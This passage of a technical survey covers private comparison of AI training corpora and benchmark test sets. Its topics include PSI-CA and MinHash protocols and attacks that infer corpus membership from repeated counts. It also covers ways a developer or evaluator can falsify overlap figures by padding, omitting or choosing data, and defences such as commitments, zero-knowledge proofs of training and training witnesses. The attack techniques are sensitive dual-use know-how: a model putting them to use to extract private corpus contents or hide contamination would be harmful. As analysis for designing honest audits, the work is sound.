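Liang and colleagues compared their protocol with randomised response and with Sketch-Flip-Merge, a noisy sketch that Hehir and colleagues designed to estimate the sizes of sets and their unions. They used sets of a million elements and gave each method the same amount of traffic. Since they had no code for Sketch-Flip-Merge, they measured the error in the size of the union instead of J, which they say slightly favoured that method. Their protocol was still the most accurate for sketches of 100 to 500 hashes. Extra traffic made randomised response less accurate, because each additional hash value required more noise.

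### Attacks that combine many counts

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how intersection sizes expose the members of a set. The attacker starts with a list of candidates and gets a count of how many are in the set, then gets the count for half the list. Subtraction gives the count for the other half. The attacker keeps splitting the groups, and can stop with any group whose count is zero or equal to its size, because then either none or all of its candidates are in the set.

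Guo and colleagues improved the attack by taking into account that candidates with certain features are more likely to be members. In a contact-tracing scenario, the improved attack found an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs. A training corpus has similar patterns, so an attacker who finds one chapter of a book can expect to find the others.

Attackers can do better by adjusting the size of each group to the number of queries they have left. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) gives the example of eight candidates, three of whom are members, with one query left. Asking about four candidates determines the membership of 0.57 candidates on average, while asking about two determines it for 0.93. Jiang and colleagues also designed a statistical attack that tolerates some mistakes by labelling everyone in a group as a member once about 90% of the group are. With 50 queries,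 it classified most people in a test correctly, with error rates of about 6%.

Text can be easier to attack than a list of people, because one document supplies many shingles. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of ten books are in a corpus. The attacker enters one shingle from the first book, two from the second, four from the third, doubling each time up to 512 from the tenth. If the corpus contains each book either whole or not at all, and the attacker avoids stock phrases, one exact count of the shared shingles reveals which books it contains. A count of 37 is 1 + 4 + 32, so the corpus contains the first, third and sixth books. Jiang and colleagues describe a related attack on protocols that reveal a sum of values attached to the shared elements.

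Reporting the size of the union instead of the intersection does not prevent leakage. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Output* that any attack on private set intersection cardinality (PSI-CA) also works on union sizes, with three additional queries.

### Limits on the size and number of queries

A developer could refuse queries below a minimum size, but an attacker can pad a short query with random strings of words that no corpus would contain. A developer could also withhold small results. Jiang and colleagues note that Apple's PSI-AD protocol, for example, returns an intersection size only if it exceeds a threshold. But an attacker could exceed the threshold by adding a few thousand shingles from Wikipedia that are almost certainly in the corpus.

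Limiting the number of queries is more useful, though it cannot stop the ten-book attack, which needs only one query. Raguso and colleagues argue that developers should base the limit on a proven minimum number of queries that an attack needs, because someone will probably improve on the best attack known today. They also warn that an attacker can evade the limit by using several identities. This matters less when a developer deals with a few named evaluators under contract, but those evaluators could still pool their results.

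Another defence is to make each party commit to its set before the first run. Raguso and colleagues cite PICS, a system that uses cryptographic proofs to check that the party enters the committed set in every run. This would prevent the evaluator from adding a passage between runs, but not from choosing a revealing set at the start.

Noise can protect against repeated queries if the parties set a privacy budget, a total ε for all their runs. In the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so ten runs with a total of ε = 1 need ten times as much noise in each. For two corpora of 10¹² shingles, protecting a novel would then add an error of 0.085 to each estimate from 500 hashes. A larger sketch mostly solves this problem, since with 18,400 hashes the added error would be only about 0.004. The developer cannot avoid using up the budget by reusing stored answers, because the protocol hides whether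 a query is a repeat.

Jiang and colleagues tested their statistical attack against this kind of noise, with 30 queries and total budgets of 1, 5 and 10. The noise weakened the attack, but Raguso and colleagues concluded from the results that the attack remained effective. A budget of 10 is a weak test, since it lets the odds about any one person change by a factor of 22,000. Even a strict budget does not hide facts about groups. If a noisy count shows that nearly everyone in a group is a member, an attacker who guesses that any particular person is a member will usually be right. The chapters of a book are such a group, so the developer has to add enough noise to hide the whole book.

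### Hiding the mix of sources

A developer's most valuable secret may be the mix of its corpus, meaning how much is code, scientific papers, licensed news or synthetic text. Differential privacy for single shingles, or even for whole novels, does not hide this mix. Liang and colleagues point out that differential privacy is meant to hide individual contributions and allows the result to reveal collective information.

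Suppose a competitor enters a public code collection of 2 × 10¹¹ shingles, and the developer's corpus has 10¹². If the corpus contains the whole collection, J is 0.2. If it contains half, J is 0.09. With 500 hashes and enough noise to hide whether the corpus contains any particular novel, the standard error is about 0.02 or less, so one run would distinguish the two cases. Noise strong enough to hide a source that makes up 5% of the corpus would add an error of 0.19, which is too large to distinguish them.

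The developer has to protect its recipe by controlling which comparisons take place. It can require a partner to enter the partner's actual training corpus instead of a collection chosen to probe the recipe, though it then needs some way to check that the partner has complied. It can also agree to release only whether J is above a threshold, which reveals one bit per run. A developer that publishes a noisy sketch loses this control, because anyone can compare the sketch with one collection after another.

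## When a party chooses its set to mislead

A developer can produce a false overlap figure without breaking any cryptography. It can follow every step of the protocol but enter a set that differs from its training data. An evaluator can cheat in the same way with its test set.

### A few shingles that spoil a sketch

MinHash's error bound holds only if the parties fixed their sets before anyone knew the hash functions. Otherwise a party can choose shingles by their hash values, and the shingles in the union are no longer all equally likely to have the lowest hash value.

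Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos, in *The Case of Adversarial Inputs for Secure Similarity Approximation Protocols*, measured how wrong the estimate can be when a party chooses its set to mislead. The cheating party could only add elements to its set before sketching it, and otherwise followed the protocol. They compared each set with an altered copy of itself, using sketches of 200 hashes. For sets of 10,000 elements, the additions made up about 2% of the altered copy, so the true Jaccard index was 0.98. The estimate was 0.1 or less in all 5,000 trials.

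Larger sets are easier to disguise, because a party never has to add more elements than there are hashes, however large the set. With sets of only 500 elements, the additions made up 27% of the copy. If two developers had 10¹² shingles each and J = 0.25, adding 500 shingles would be enough to bring an estimate from 500 hashes close to zero. Anyone reading a random sample of the documents would almost certainly miss them.

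A developer might choose a misleading set to sell its data to a partner as new, or to hide that it copied a rival's corpus. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos give the example of a defendant in a lawsuit who wants a similarity search to miss incriminating documents. They studied only attempts to make similar sets look different, and left the reverse as an open problem.

FracMinHash has a similar weakness. At s = 0.01 the estimate depends on 1% of the corpus, so a developer that knows the seed only has to falsify that part. PSI-CA on the full sets doesn't have this weakness because it takes no sample.

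### Committing to the set before drawing the seed

The obvious defence is to make both parties fix their sets while the hash functions are still unknown:

1. Each party hashes its documents, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last value, its root, serves as the commitment. The parties exchange roots.
2. Each party picks a random number and sends a commitment to it.
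3. Both parties reveal their numbers and hash them together to get the seed.
4. Each party sketches its set with that seed, and they run PSI-CA as before.

Without step 2, the last party to reveal its number could choose one that gave it a convenient seed. Even with step 2, that party can refuse to reveal its number and ask to start again, so the parties should treat a refusal as a failed comparison. They could also take the seed from a public source of random bits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such a source to fix the order in which a model sees its training data.

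Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos accept that committing to the data before seeing the seed works if all the data exist at the start. But a party that adds data later already knows the seed. Fresh seeds would solve this, but every party would have to sketch all its data again, which the two researchers think defeats the purpose of sketching. This objection is serious for hospitals that constantly compare new patient records, but much less so for two developers who compare corpora once or twice a year, since each needs only one more pass over its data per comparison.

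More seriously, the commitment does not force a party to sketch the set it committed to. A developer could commit to its real corpus and then enter a sketch of something else. To rule this out, the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the sketch came from the committed corpus without revealing the corpus.

The developer has to prove two things about each position in the sketch. The first, that the shingle with the minimum hash value comes from a document in the committed tree, is fairly easy to prove. In a tree of a billion documents, the path from a document to the root takes only about 30 hashes. The second, that no other shingle has a lower value, is much harder because the proof has to cover the whole corpus. Spot checks aren't enough, since leaving out a single shingle can change a minimum.

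*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that committing to 2²⁸ numbers, about 1.1 gigabytes, and producing a basic proof about them takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. At that rate, the 8 terabytes of hash values for a corpus of 10¹² shingles would take about 40 days, or an hour on a thousand processors. Proving that the developer computed all those hashes correctly would take considerably longer. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos leave proofs of correct sketching to future work. A secure enclave could attest to the same step with far less computation, if both parties trust the hardware.

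### Keeping the seed on a server

Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos propose a different defence, in which a third party runs a server that keeps the hash functions secret. Each party works with the server to produce an encrypted sketch of its set, without showing the server the set or learning the hash functions. The party cannot read its own sketch, because it could otherwise work out the functions from enough hash values.

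The server can compare between 30 and 600 pairs of sketches a second, but making the sketches requires a lot of communication. The party and the server exchanged about 13 megabytes to make the sketch for a set of 1,000 elements. At that rate, a corpus of 10¹² shingles would require at least 13 petabytes, so the method is practical only for small sets.

The defence also fails if the server gives the seed to one of the parties. A party that runs many comparisons might learn enough from the results to choose a misleading set. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos suggest limiting the rate of comparisons but do not work out a safe limit.

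Research on cardinality sketches, which estimate the number of distinct elements in a set, gives some idea of how many queries a party might need to build a misleading set. Some of these sketches, like MinHash, keep the smallest hash values. A sketch of size k can correctly answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with k if no query depends on earlier answers. But in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ahmadian and Cohen (2024) showed that an attacker who uses earlier answers can build a set that defeats the standard estimators after a number of queries proportional to k. Their attack on HyperLogLog, a widely used sketch, needed 4k queries. They also proved that an attacker can defeat any estimator for the known types of sketch with a number of queries proportional to k². *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) extends this result to much broader classes of sketches.

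For k = 500, 4k is 2,000 and k² is 250,000. These results are about set sizes, not the Jaccard index, so they don't prove any particular limit is safe. They suggest that a few dozen comparisons per seed would leave a comfortable margin.

Cryptographers have also looked for hashes that stay accurate when an attacker knows the hash function and chooses the inputs. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) presents one that shows whether two strings of bits differ in at least t places. To find inputs that give a wrong answer, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If each bit records whether a set contains a particular shingle, the hash shows whether at least t shingles appear in only one of the two sets.

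This could help identify near-identical documents but not compare corpora. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025), which covers a related distance measure, reports high compression for small thresholds, but two developers' corpora of 10¹² shingles each with a Jaccard index of 0.25 differ in 1.2 trillion shingles. The 2025 scheme also prevents errors in only one direction and does not provably hide the input. Neither scheme estimates the Jaccard index.

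### Padding a set

A cheat can also lower the Jaccard index without knowing the seed, by adding a large amount of junk. The sketch is then accurate, but it describes the padded set. The table shows the effect of padding by one of two developers, who each start with 10¹² shingles and have 4 × 10¹¹ in common. In the last two columns, the honest developer has converted J into containment, the share of its own corpus that appears to be in the other one.

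| Shingles the dishonest developer adds | J | Containment if it states its padded size | Containment if it states 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 40% | 40% |
| 10¹² junk shingles | 0.15 | 40% | 27% |
| 5 × 10¹² junk shingles | 0.06 | 40% | 11% |
| 3 × 10¹¹ shingles that only the other developer has | 0.44 | 70% | 61% |

Adding junk does not change the number of shared shingles, so the honest developer can still calculate the true 40% if it knows how many shingles the other party entered. MinHash makes padding harder to detect because it hides that number, whereas PSI-CA on the full sets reveals it.

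In the last row, the cheat inflates the overlap by adding text it never trained on but expects the other developer to have, such as public web pages. It might do this to support a claim that a rival copied its data. The intersection really is larger, so knowing the sizes does not help.

If a developer has committed to its documents, an auditor can pick some at random and read them. If half of the corpus is obvious junk, the chance that 20 random documents all look genuine is about one in a million (assuming the junk documents are about as long as the real ones). But the developer could pad its corpus with public web pages or text from a language model, which would look like ordinary training data. The auditor would then need evidence that the developer had trained on that text.

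### A dishonest evaluator

A developer cannot lower the containment of a test set by padding its corpus, because the calculation divides by the size of the test set, but the evaluator controls that size. Suppose a corpus contains 41,200 of a test set's million shingles, or 4.1%. If the evaluator adds 100,000 shingles from Wikipedia articles that are in the corpus, the figure rises to 12.8%. If the evaluator instead adds a million shingles of newly written text, the figure falls to 2.1%, which might help the evaluator advertise the test as clean.

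An evaluator that wants to incriminate a developer can also select its questions after seeing which ones match. It might check 10,000 questions, find that 200 are in the corpus, and publish a "test" of those 200 and 200 others. It could then accurately report that half of the test had leaked. An evaluator with no interest in testing the model could also use the comparison to find out whether the corpus contains particular books.

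The evaluator should publish a dated commitment to the test set before the first comparison. The evaluator could still choose a misleading set at the start, so an auditor whom both parties trust should also read the questions. A test set of a few thousand items is small enough to read in full, unlike a training corpus. The auditor can look for passages from novels, long quotations and anything else that does not belong in a test.

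The auditor can also measure how much of the test set appears in a public web corpus. If the developer's corpus contains 60% of the test set's shingles and the public corpus contains 58%, most of the overlap probably comes from widely copied text, which may include leaked questions. In that case, the developer is no worse than anyone else who trained on the web.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) similarly concludes that when an audit uses cryptographic proofs to certify a model's properties, the auditor should choose the audit data independently of both the model and its training set. For a test set, this means the evaluator should not use earlier overlap results to pick the questions, and the developer should not see the questions before it finalizes its corpus.

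In the PSI-CA protocol with two secret exponents, only the evaluator learns the count, so it could also lie about the result. The auditor can check the result if the developer signs its messages and the evaluator keeps them. The auditor uses those messages, the test set and the evaluator's secret exponent to repeat the last step and recompute the count.

### Leaving documents out

Leaving documents out of its set is the simplest way for a developer to cheat and the hardest to detect. Everything the developer sends during the protocol depends only on the set it enters, so its messages look just like those of an honest developer that never had the missing documents. No two-party protocol can therefore distinguish the two developers.

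A developer can hide a serious leak by leaving out a small part of its training corpus. Fine-tuning data made up less than 2% of the training tokens for the largest K2 model. If all the leaked questions are in a part of that size, the developer can omit it and the corpus will look almost as large as before. The developer only needs to suspect where test questions are likely to be, and can do this without seeing the test set.

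Omission also works between two developers. In the example with J = 0.25, a developer that leaves out half of the shared text lowers the index to 0.125. It may know which text is shared if it copied or bought the data from the other developer.

An evaluator can catch the crudest cases with control passages taken from pages that almost every web corpus contains. If none of them match, the developer has probably entered random numbers or left out its web data. The controls will not reveal whether a developer removed only its fine-tuning data.

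A commitment can help prove an omission later. Suppose a whistleblower or a lawsuit reveals that the developer trained on a certain document. If the committed set left out that document, the developer could not show a path from it to the root. But this works only if someone finds out about the document, and in many cases no one would.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

To detect an omission without relying on a leak, the evaluator needs evidence about the training run. The developer would have to prove that it trained the model on the committed data and nothing else.

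*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The proofs reveal nothing else about the model or the data. Most existing methods prove every step of the training. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, does this for small image classifiers and recommender systems. The developer can then prove the result of any calculation on the same data, such as an overlap count. But the developer has to run the calculation itself, so it would see the test questions. For a secret test, the developer would instead have to prove that the set it entered into PSI came from the committed data.

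Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on arithmetic precision. For language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, partly because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, but not all at once, because the system handles one layer at a time.

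Pretraining a leading model this way is not feasible. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a two-month run would take more than 80,000 years on the same hardware.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design that proves only randomly chosen steps. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, the initial weights and the model's architecture. During training, it keeps publishing hashes of intermediate results. An auditor then challenges the developer to prove that particular steps produced those results. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Most of that increase comes from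 making the calculations exactly repeatable.

Hashes alone would not be enough, because a developer could invent a consistent set of them for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent device to record the traffic between the developer's machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on such network taps, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature. Nobody has yet built the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and they expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. Their design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which the ZebraLogic puzzles leaked into Olmo 3's training.

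*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a language model to an approved dataset without proving each training step, and can produce a proof in under a second. The proof is evidence that the developer used the approved data, but it does not rule out the use of other data, so it cannot reveal data that the developer left out of its set.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model's results and leaves its training data out of the proof. The developer commits to the weights, then an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes 131 seconds. Questions that the auditor writes after the commitment cannot have been in the training data. But the developer sees the questions, so the auditor can use each set only once.

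### Recording the run with Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of the cryptographic proof with a running record and random checks. A separate program works alongside the training code and does the following for each update to the model:

1. It records a hash of the batch of data and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update.
2. It signs the record and includes a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot change an earlier record without breaking the chain.
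3. It decides at random whether to check the update. The developer has already committed to the result and cannot predict the choice.
4. If it checks the update, it runs the calculation again with the recorded data and compares the results.

A verifier later checks the chain and confirms that the finished model matches a fingerprint in it, so the developer cannot continue training after the record ends and pass off the result as the recorded model.

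Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Checking 1% of updates made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is small enough for ordinary use, but they ran these tests on two graphics processors, whereas leading developers train on many thousands.

At a checking rate of 1%, a developer that secretly uses different data in m updates escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵐ. That is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Liu and Sharma show that their method reliably catches the amounts of hidden data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model, but a test set can be much smaller. Ten thousand questions of 100 tokens each come to a million tokens, which would fit into one update of a large model. Seeing the questions once might not raise the score much, but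 a developer could repeat them in a dozen updates and still escape detection 89% of the time. More frequent checks would reduce this risk but require more computation.

The guarantee also depends on the program that keeps the record, which runs on the developer's own machines. Its code is scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter, and the guarantee relies on the engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour. A large developer could spend months trying to break the program, and if it succeeded, it could sign any records it liked. The formal security proof instead assumes a program whose execution comes with a cryptographic proof. That program would be slower, and the reported running times are for the scrambled version.

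Liu and Sharma also assume that the verifier has at least the finished model's weights. A company that offers its model only online would have to give the weights to an auditor, and then show that its customers are using the same model.

### Why an exact record can still miss a leak

The record lets a verifier check whether the developer trained on a particular text. Liu and Sharma's program hashes every run of a fixed number of tokens (32 in their example) in the training data. The verifier hashes the text the same way and looks for matches. Unlike most earlier methods, this can show that a text was absent as well as present.

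Anyone who has the record can use these hashes to test guesses about the corpus, as they could with the plain hashes that two parties might exchange. To keep the comparison private, the developer would have to withhold the record from the evaluator and prove that it entered the same runs of tokens into PSI. None of the systems above includes that step.

Even with such a proof, the answer would apply only to exact copies, because changing every 32nd token of a passage removes all matches. A verifier who finds no match for a test question learns only that the training data contain no 32-token run from that question.

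A developer could use a language model to reword the test questions, then train its own model on the reworded versions. Even if the developer entered its complete corpus, sketched it correctly and gave the auditor an accurate record of every update, the measured overlap could still be zero.

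## Paraphrases, translations and other inexact copies

Shingles reveal copying only where the wording stays the same. A 50-word test question has 38 shingles of 13 words. If a website copies the question and changes one word near the middle, 13 of those shingles change. The original and the copy then share 25 shingles out of a union of 51, so their Jaccard index J is 0.49. If the website instead changes the words at positions 13, 26 and 39, the two versions share no shingles and J is 0, although 47 of the 50 words are the same.

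Five-word shingles are less sensitive to edits. The question has 46 of them, and the same three changes alter only 15, which leaves J at 31/61, or 0.51. Moving text lowers J less than replacing words does. If the question consists of two 25-word sentences and the website swaps them, J is still 0.52 with 13-word shingles.

### The price of shorter shingles

Short shingles are more likely to match by chance. Suppose, very roughly, that 100 words are plausible at each point in a text. There are then 100⁵, or ten billion, plausible five-word runs, so a trillion-word corpus would contain a typical one about 100 times whether or not it contained the test question. The table applies this assumption to four shingle lengths.

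| Shingle length in words | J after one change | J after three changes | Expected chance occurrences of one shingle in a trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.49 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1,000,000 |

An evaluator who looked up five-word shingles in a whole corpus would find nearly all of them, so every question would look contaminated. Short shingles work only when the parties compare a question with one passage at a time, because an unrelated passage is unlikely to contain many of the same shingles. A corpus of 10¹² shingles would have to be split into about 33 billion question-length passages. Even then, MinHash with 20 bands of five values each would find a copy of a question with three changed words only about half the time.

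### Searching Olmo 3 for reworded test items

A thorough rewording leaves few shared runs of any useful length. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which AI2 has published. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, and searched it in two stages:

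1. An embedding model converted each training text and each test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to each item. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
2. From the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, they took 100 per item, either the top 100 or a random 100. A language model judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged.

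The search found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for just 28% of the CodeForces problems. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries built from logic trees.

These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if it states the same task, states a larger task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function containing the formula. Almost any large collection of code would contain such a function. Another task is to find the substring of a binary string with the greatest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s. Its duplicate is the problem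 of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, which the same algorithm solves. Many teachers would consider that problem legitimate practice for the test task.

Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type:

| Relationship of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
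| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Restatements, paraphrases and translations, the kinds most people would call copies, make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The table counts pairs, so it does not show how many test items would still have a duplicate under this narrower definition.

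The judge also made mistakes, which the researchers measured by comparing its answers with their own hand labels for 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training text stated a larger task, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, depending on the type of pair.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed real duplicates and they checked only the closest texts. But false alarms raise the figures, since a single one can make an item look contaminated. With 500 candidates per item, a false-alarm rate of one in 500 would give the average item one false duplicate, though the second model should have removed many of these. The MBPP result is fairly safe because about 40% of the candidates sampled from the closest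 0.1% were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. The 76% for CodeForces is less certain, since the researchers typically found only a few duplicates per problem.

### How little the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the share that each removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
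|---|---|---|
| MinHash with J of at least 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All methods together, including two code-comparison tools run only on MBPP | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The 0.09% for CodeForces is a single pair out of 1,150. AI2 had already filtered Olmo 3's training data, which probably removed some of the easiest matches before the search began. Still, the filters missed most of the nearly word-for-word pairs, and a private version of the filters would miss them too.

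### Do the missed duplicates raise scores?

To measure how such duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 MuSR mysteries into halves and generated four new versions of each mystery in one half, keeping the reasoning needed to solve it. They mixed these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and trained three small models on it for ten passes. On the other half of the mysteries, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the 500 texts. An evaluator who dropped every item with a known duplicate would therefore still get an inflated score on the rest.

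The researchers chose four versions per mystery to match what they call the natural rate of duplication, 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item. But they estimated this rate from MBPP, whose elementary exercises are much more common than long logic-based mysteries, and they observed a rate of zero for MuSR itself. For Olmo 3, part of the gain also reflects a decline in the comparison model, whose score on those mysteries fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

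Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow because they mostly did not extend to related tests. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak. Their control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard for the model may not show a real improvement. Their control for the ZebraLogic puzzles was a set of science questions. Training on duplicates of MBPP, however, also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

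They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the corpus texts closest to the MuSR mysteries, none of which were duplicates, and its score barely changed. This suggests that duplicates affect scores more than texts on similar topics do. But even the closest of these texts was not very similar to the mysteries, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

### Translated test items

A translated question shares almost no shingles with the original. Among the pairs of test items and training texts that Spiesberger and colleagues sorted, about 18 from CodeForces and 12 from MBPP were written in two different human languages. In one, the MBPP item asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the training text gives the same task in a Chinese comment above a few lines of Python. These pairs are too few to show how common translated test items are in training data, and a corpus with more non-English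 text would probably contain more of them. Spiesberger and colleagues also did not measure how much training on a translated item raises a score.

An evaluator could also translate its test set into the main languages of the corpus and include the translations in the private comparison. This would take little extra computation, because twenty languages would turn a million test shingles into about 20 million, still far fewer than the corpus contains. But two translators rarely choose the same 13 words in a row, so the comparison would mainly catch copies made with the same translation program the evaluator used.

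For mathematics and programming tests, the parties could instead match the parts that translators leave alone, such as formulas, numbers and sample inputs. They would remove ordinary words and make shingles from what remains. The evaluator would have to exclude common sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The method would also miss any copy whose author had changed the numbers as well as the words.

### PSI on MinHash fingerprints

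Copies that keep much of their wording are easier to find in private. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a method by Adir and colleagues for using ordinary PSI to match records despite small changes. Each party hashes each band of every record's MinHash sketch and uses the hashes, called fingerprints, as its input to PSI. Two records match if they share at least one fingerprint.

Rausch and colleagues tested this method while designing a system for aid organisations, which want to find people registered with more than one of them without exchanging lists of names. They used 131,072 records based on North Carolina's voter roll and created duplicates with typing errors and missing or altered details. They allowed false alarms for at most 0.1% of new registrations. Under that limit, the method found 76.1% of the duplicates with 30 fingerprints per record and 86.5% with 100. Their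 own system, xDup, found 99.4%, and comparing exact Jaccard indices was about as accurate. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also note in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* that Adir and colleagues' method trades accuracy for speed.

Each new registration has 131,072 chances to match the wrong person, so keeping false alarms within the limit requires an error rate below one in 100 million for a single comparison.

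Longer fingerprints, like longer bands, reduce false matches but miss more copies. If the parties use five-word shingles and 100 fingerprints of five MinHash values each, they have a 97% chance of catching the copy of the 50-word question with three changed words. But a 50-word passage that shares only a 12-word stock phrase with the question has a Jaccard index of about 0.1, and if a million passages contain the phrase, about 800 of them would match the question. With ten values per fingerprint, these false matches would almost disappear, but the chance of catching the copy would fall to 11%.

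For 33 billion windows, the developer would enter 3.3 trillion fingerprints, about three times as many elements as in an exact check of the test set. At 80 bits each, the fingerprints would take up 33 terabytes, which a large developer could handle. Of the private methods available now, this method is the most practical for finding edited copies in a whole corpus.

### Comparing every pair of sketches

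xDup is more accurate because it compares every pair of records in full. Each party converts a record into 511 bits, each derived from one MinHash value. Two records match if they differ in at most 132 of these bits, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.48. With five-word shingles, the edited question and its original would differ in about 126 bits on average, so they would usually match. A passage that shared only the 12-word stock phrase would differ from the question in about 231 bits and would almost never match.

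To count the differing bits in private, the parties use oblivious transfer, which lets one party receive one of several messages without revealing which. In a comparison between an evaluator and a developer, it would work as follows:

1. For each of the 511 positions, the developer picks a random number m and prepares two messages, one for each value that the evaluator's bit could have. The message is m if that value equals the developer's bit and m + 1 if it does not.
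2. The evaluator receives the message for its own bit. Because m is random, the message does not reveal the developer's bit.
3. The evaluator adds up its 511 messages, and the developer adds up its random numbers. The difference between the totals is the number of bits that differ, but neither party knows both totals.
4. For every total the evaluator could have, the developer works out whether the difference would be 132 or less. The evaluator uses one more oblivious transfer to get the answer for its actual total.

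The evaluator learns only whether the two records match, and the developer learns nothing. The security proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

Rausch and colleagues report that comparing one record with about a million others takes 15.6 seconds and 649 MiB of traffic on a gigabit connection, with each party using a single thread. At that rate, checking one test question against 33 billion windows would take nearly six days and 21 terabytes of traffic. Ten thousand questions would take about 155 years and more than 200 petabytes. The developer could split the work across thousands of processors, but transferring the data alone would take more than five years at 10 Gbps. Two developers with a billion documents each would need about 470,000 years on the original hardware to compare every pair.

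The parties could use fingerprints to find candidates and run the full comparison only on those. But as Rausch and colleagues point out, choosing candidates this way can reveal information about records that turn out not to match.

### Fuzzy PSI and its limits

xDup's protocol is a form of fuzzy PSI, which finds pairs of elements that lie within a chosen distance of each other. In principle, the parties could run fuzzy PSI on embeddings to find paraphrases and translations. They would need a protocol for this, because anyone with the same embedding model could test guesses about a published embedding, as with a published hash.

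Faster fuzzy PSI protocols avoid comparing every pair of points. In the usual approach, which Yang and colleagues describe, the parties first assign labels so that any two points within the chosen distance, one from each party, get the same label. Some distant points also get the same label, so the parties then check the distance between points whose labels match.

Many protocols assign labels by dividing the space into a grid. A point near the edge of a cell may have neighbours in the next cell, so one party has to label every cell within reach of each of its points. That can be four cells per point in two dimensions, 256 in eight and about 2 × 10¹⁹ in 64. Text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

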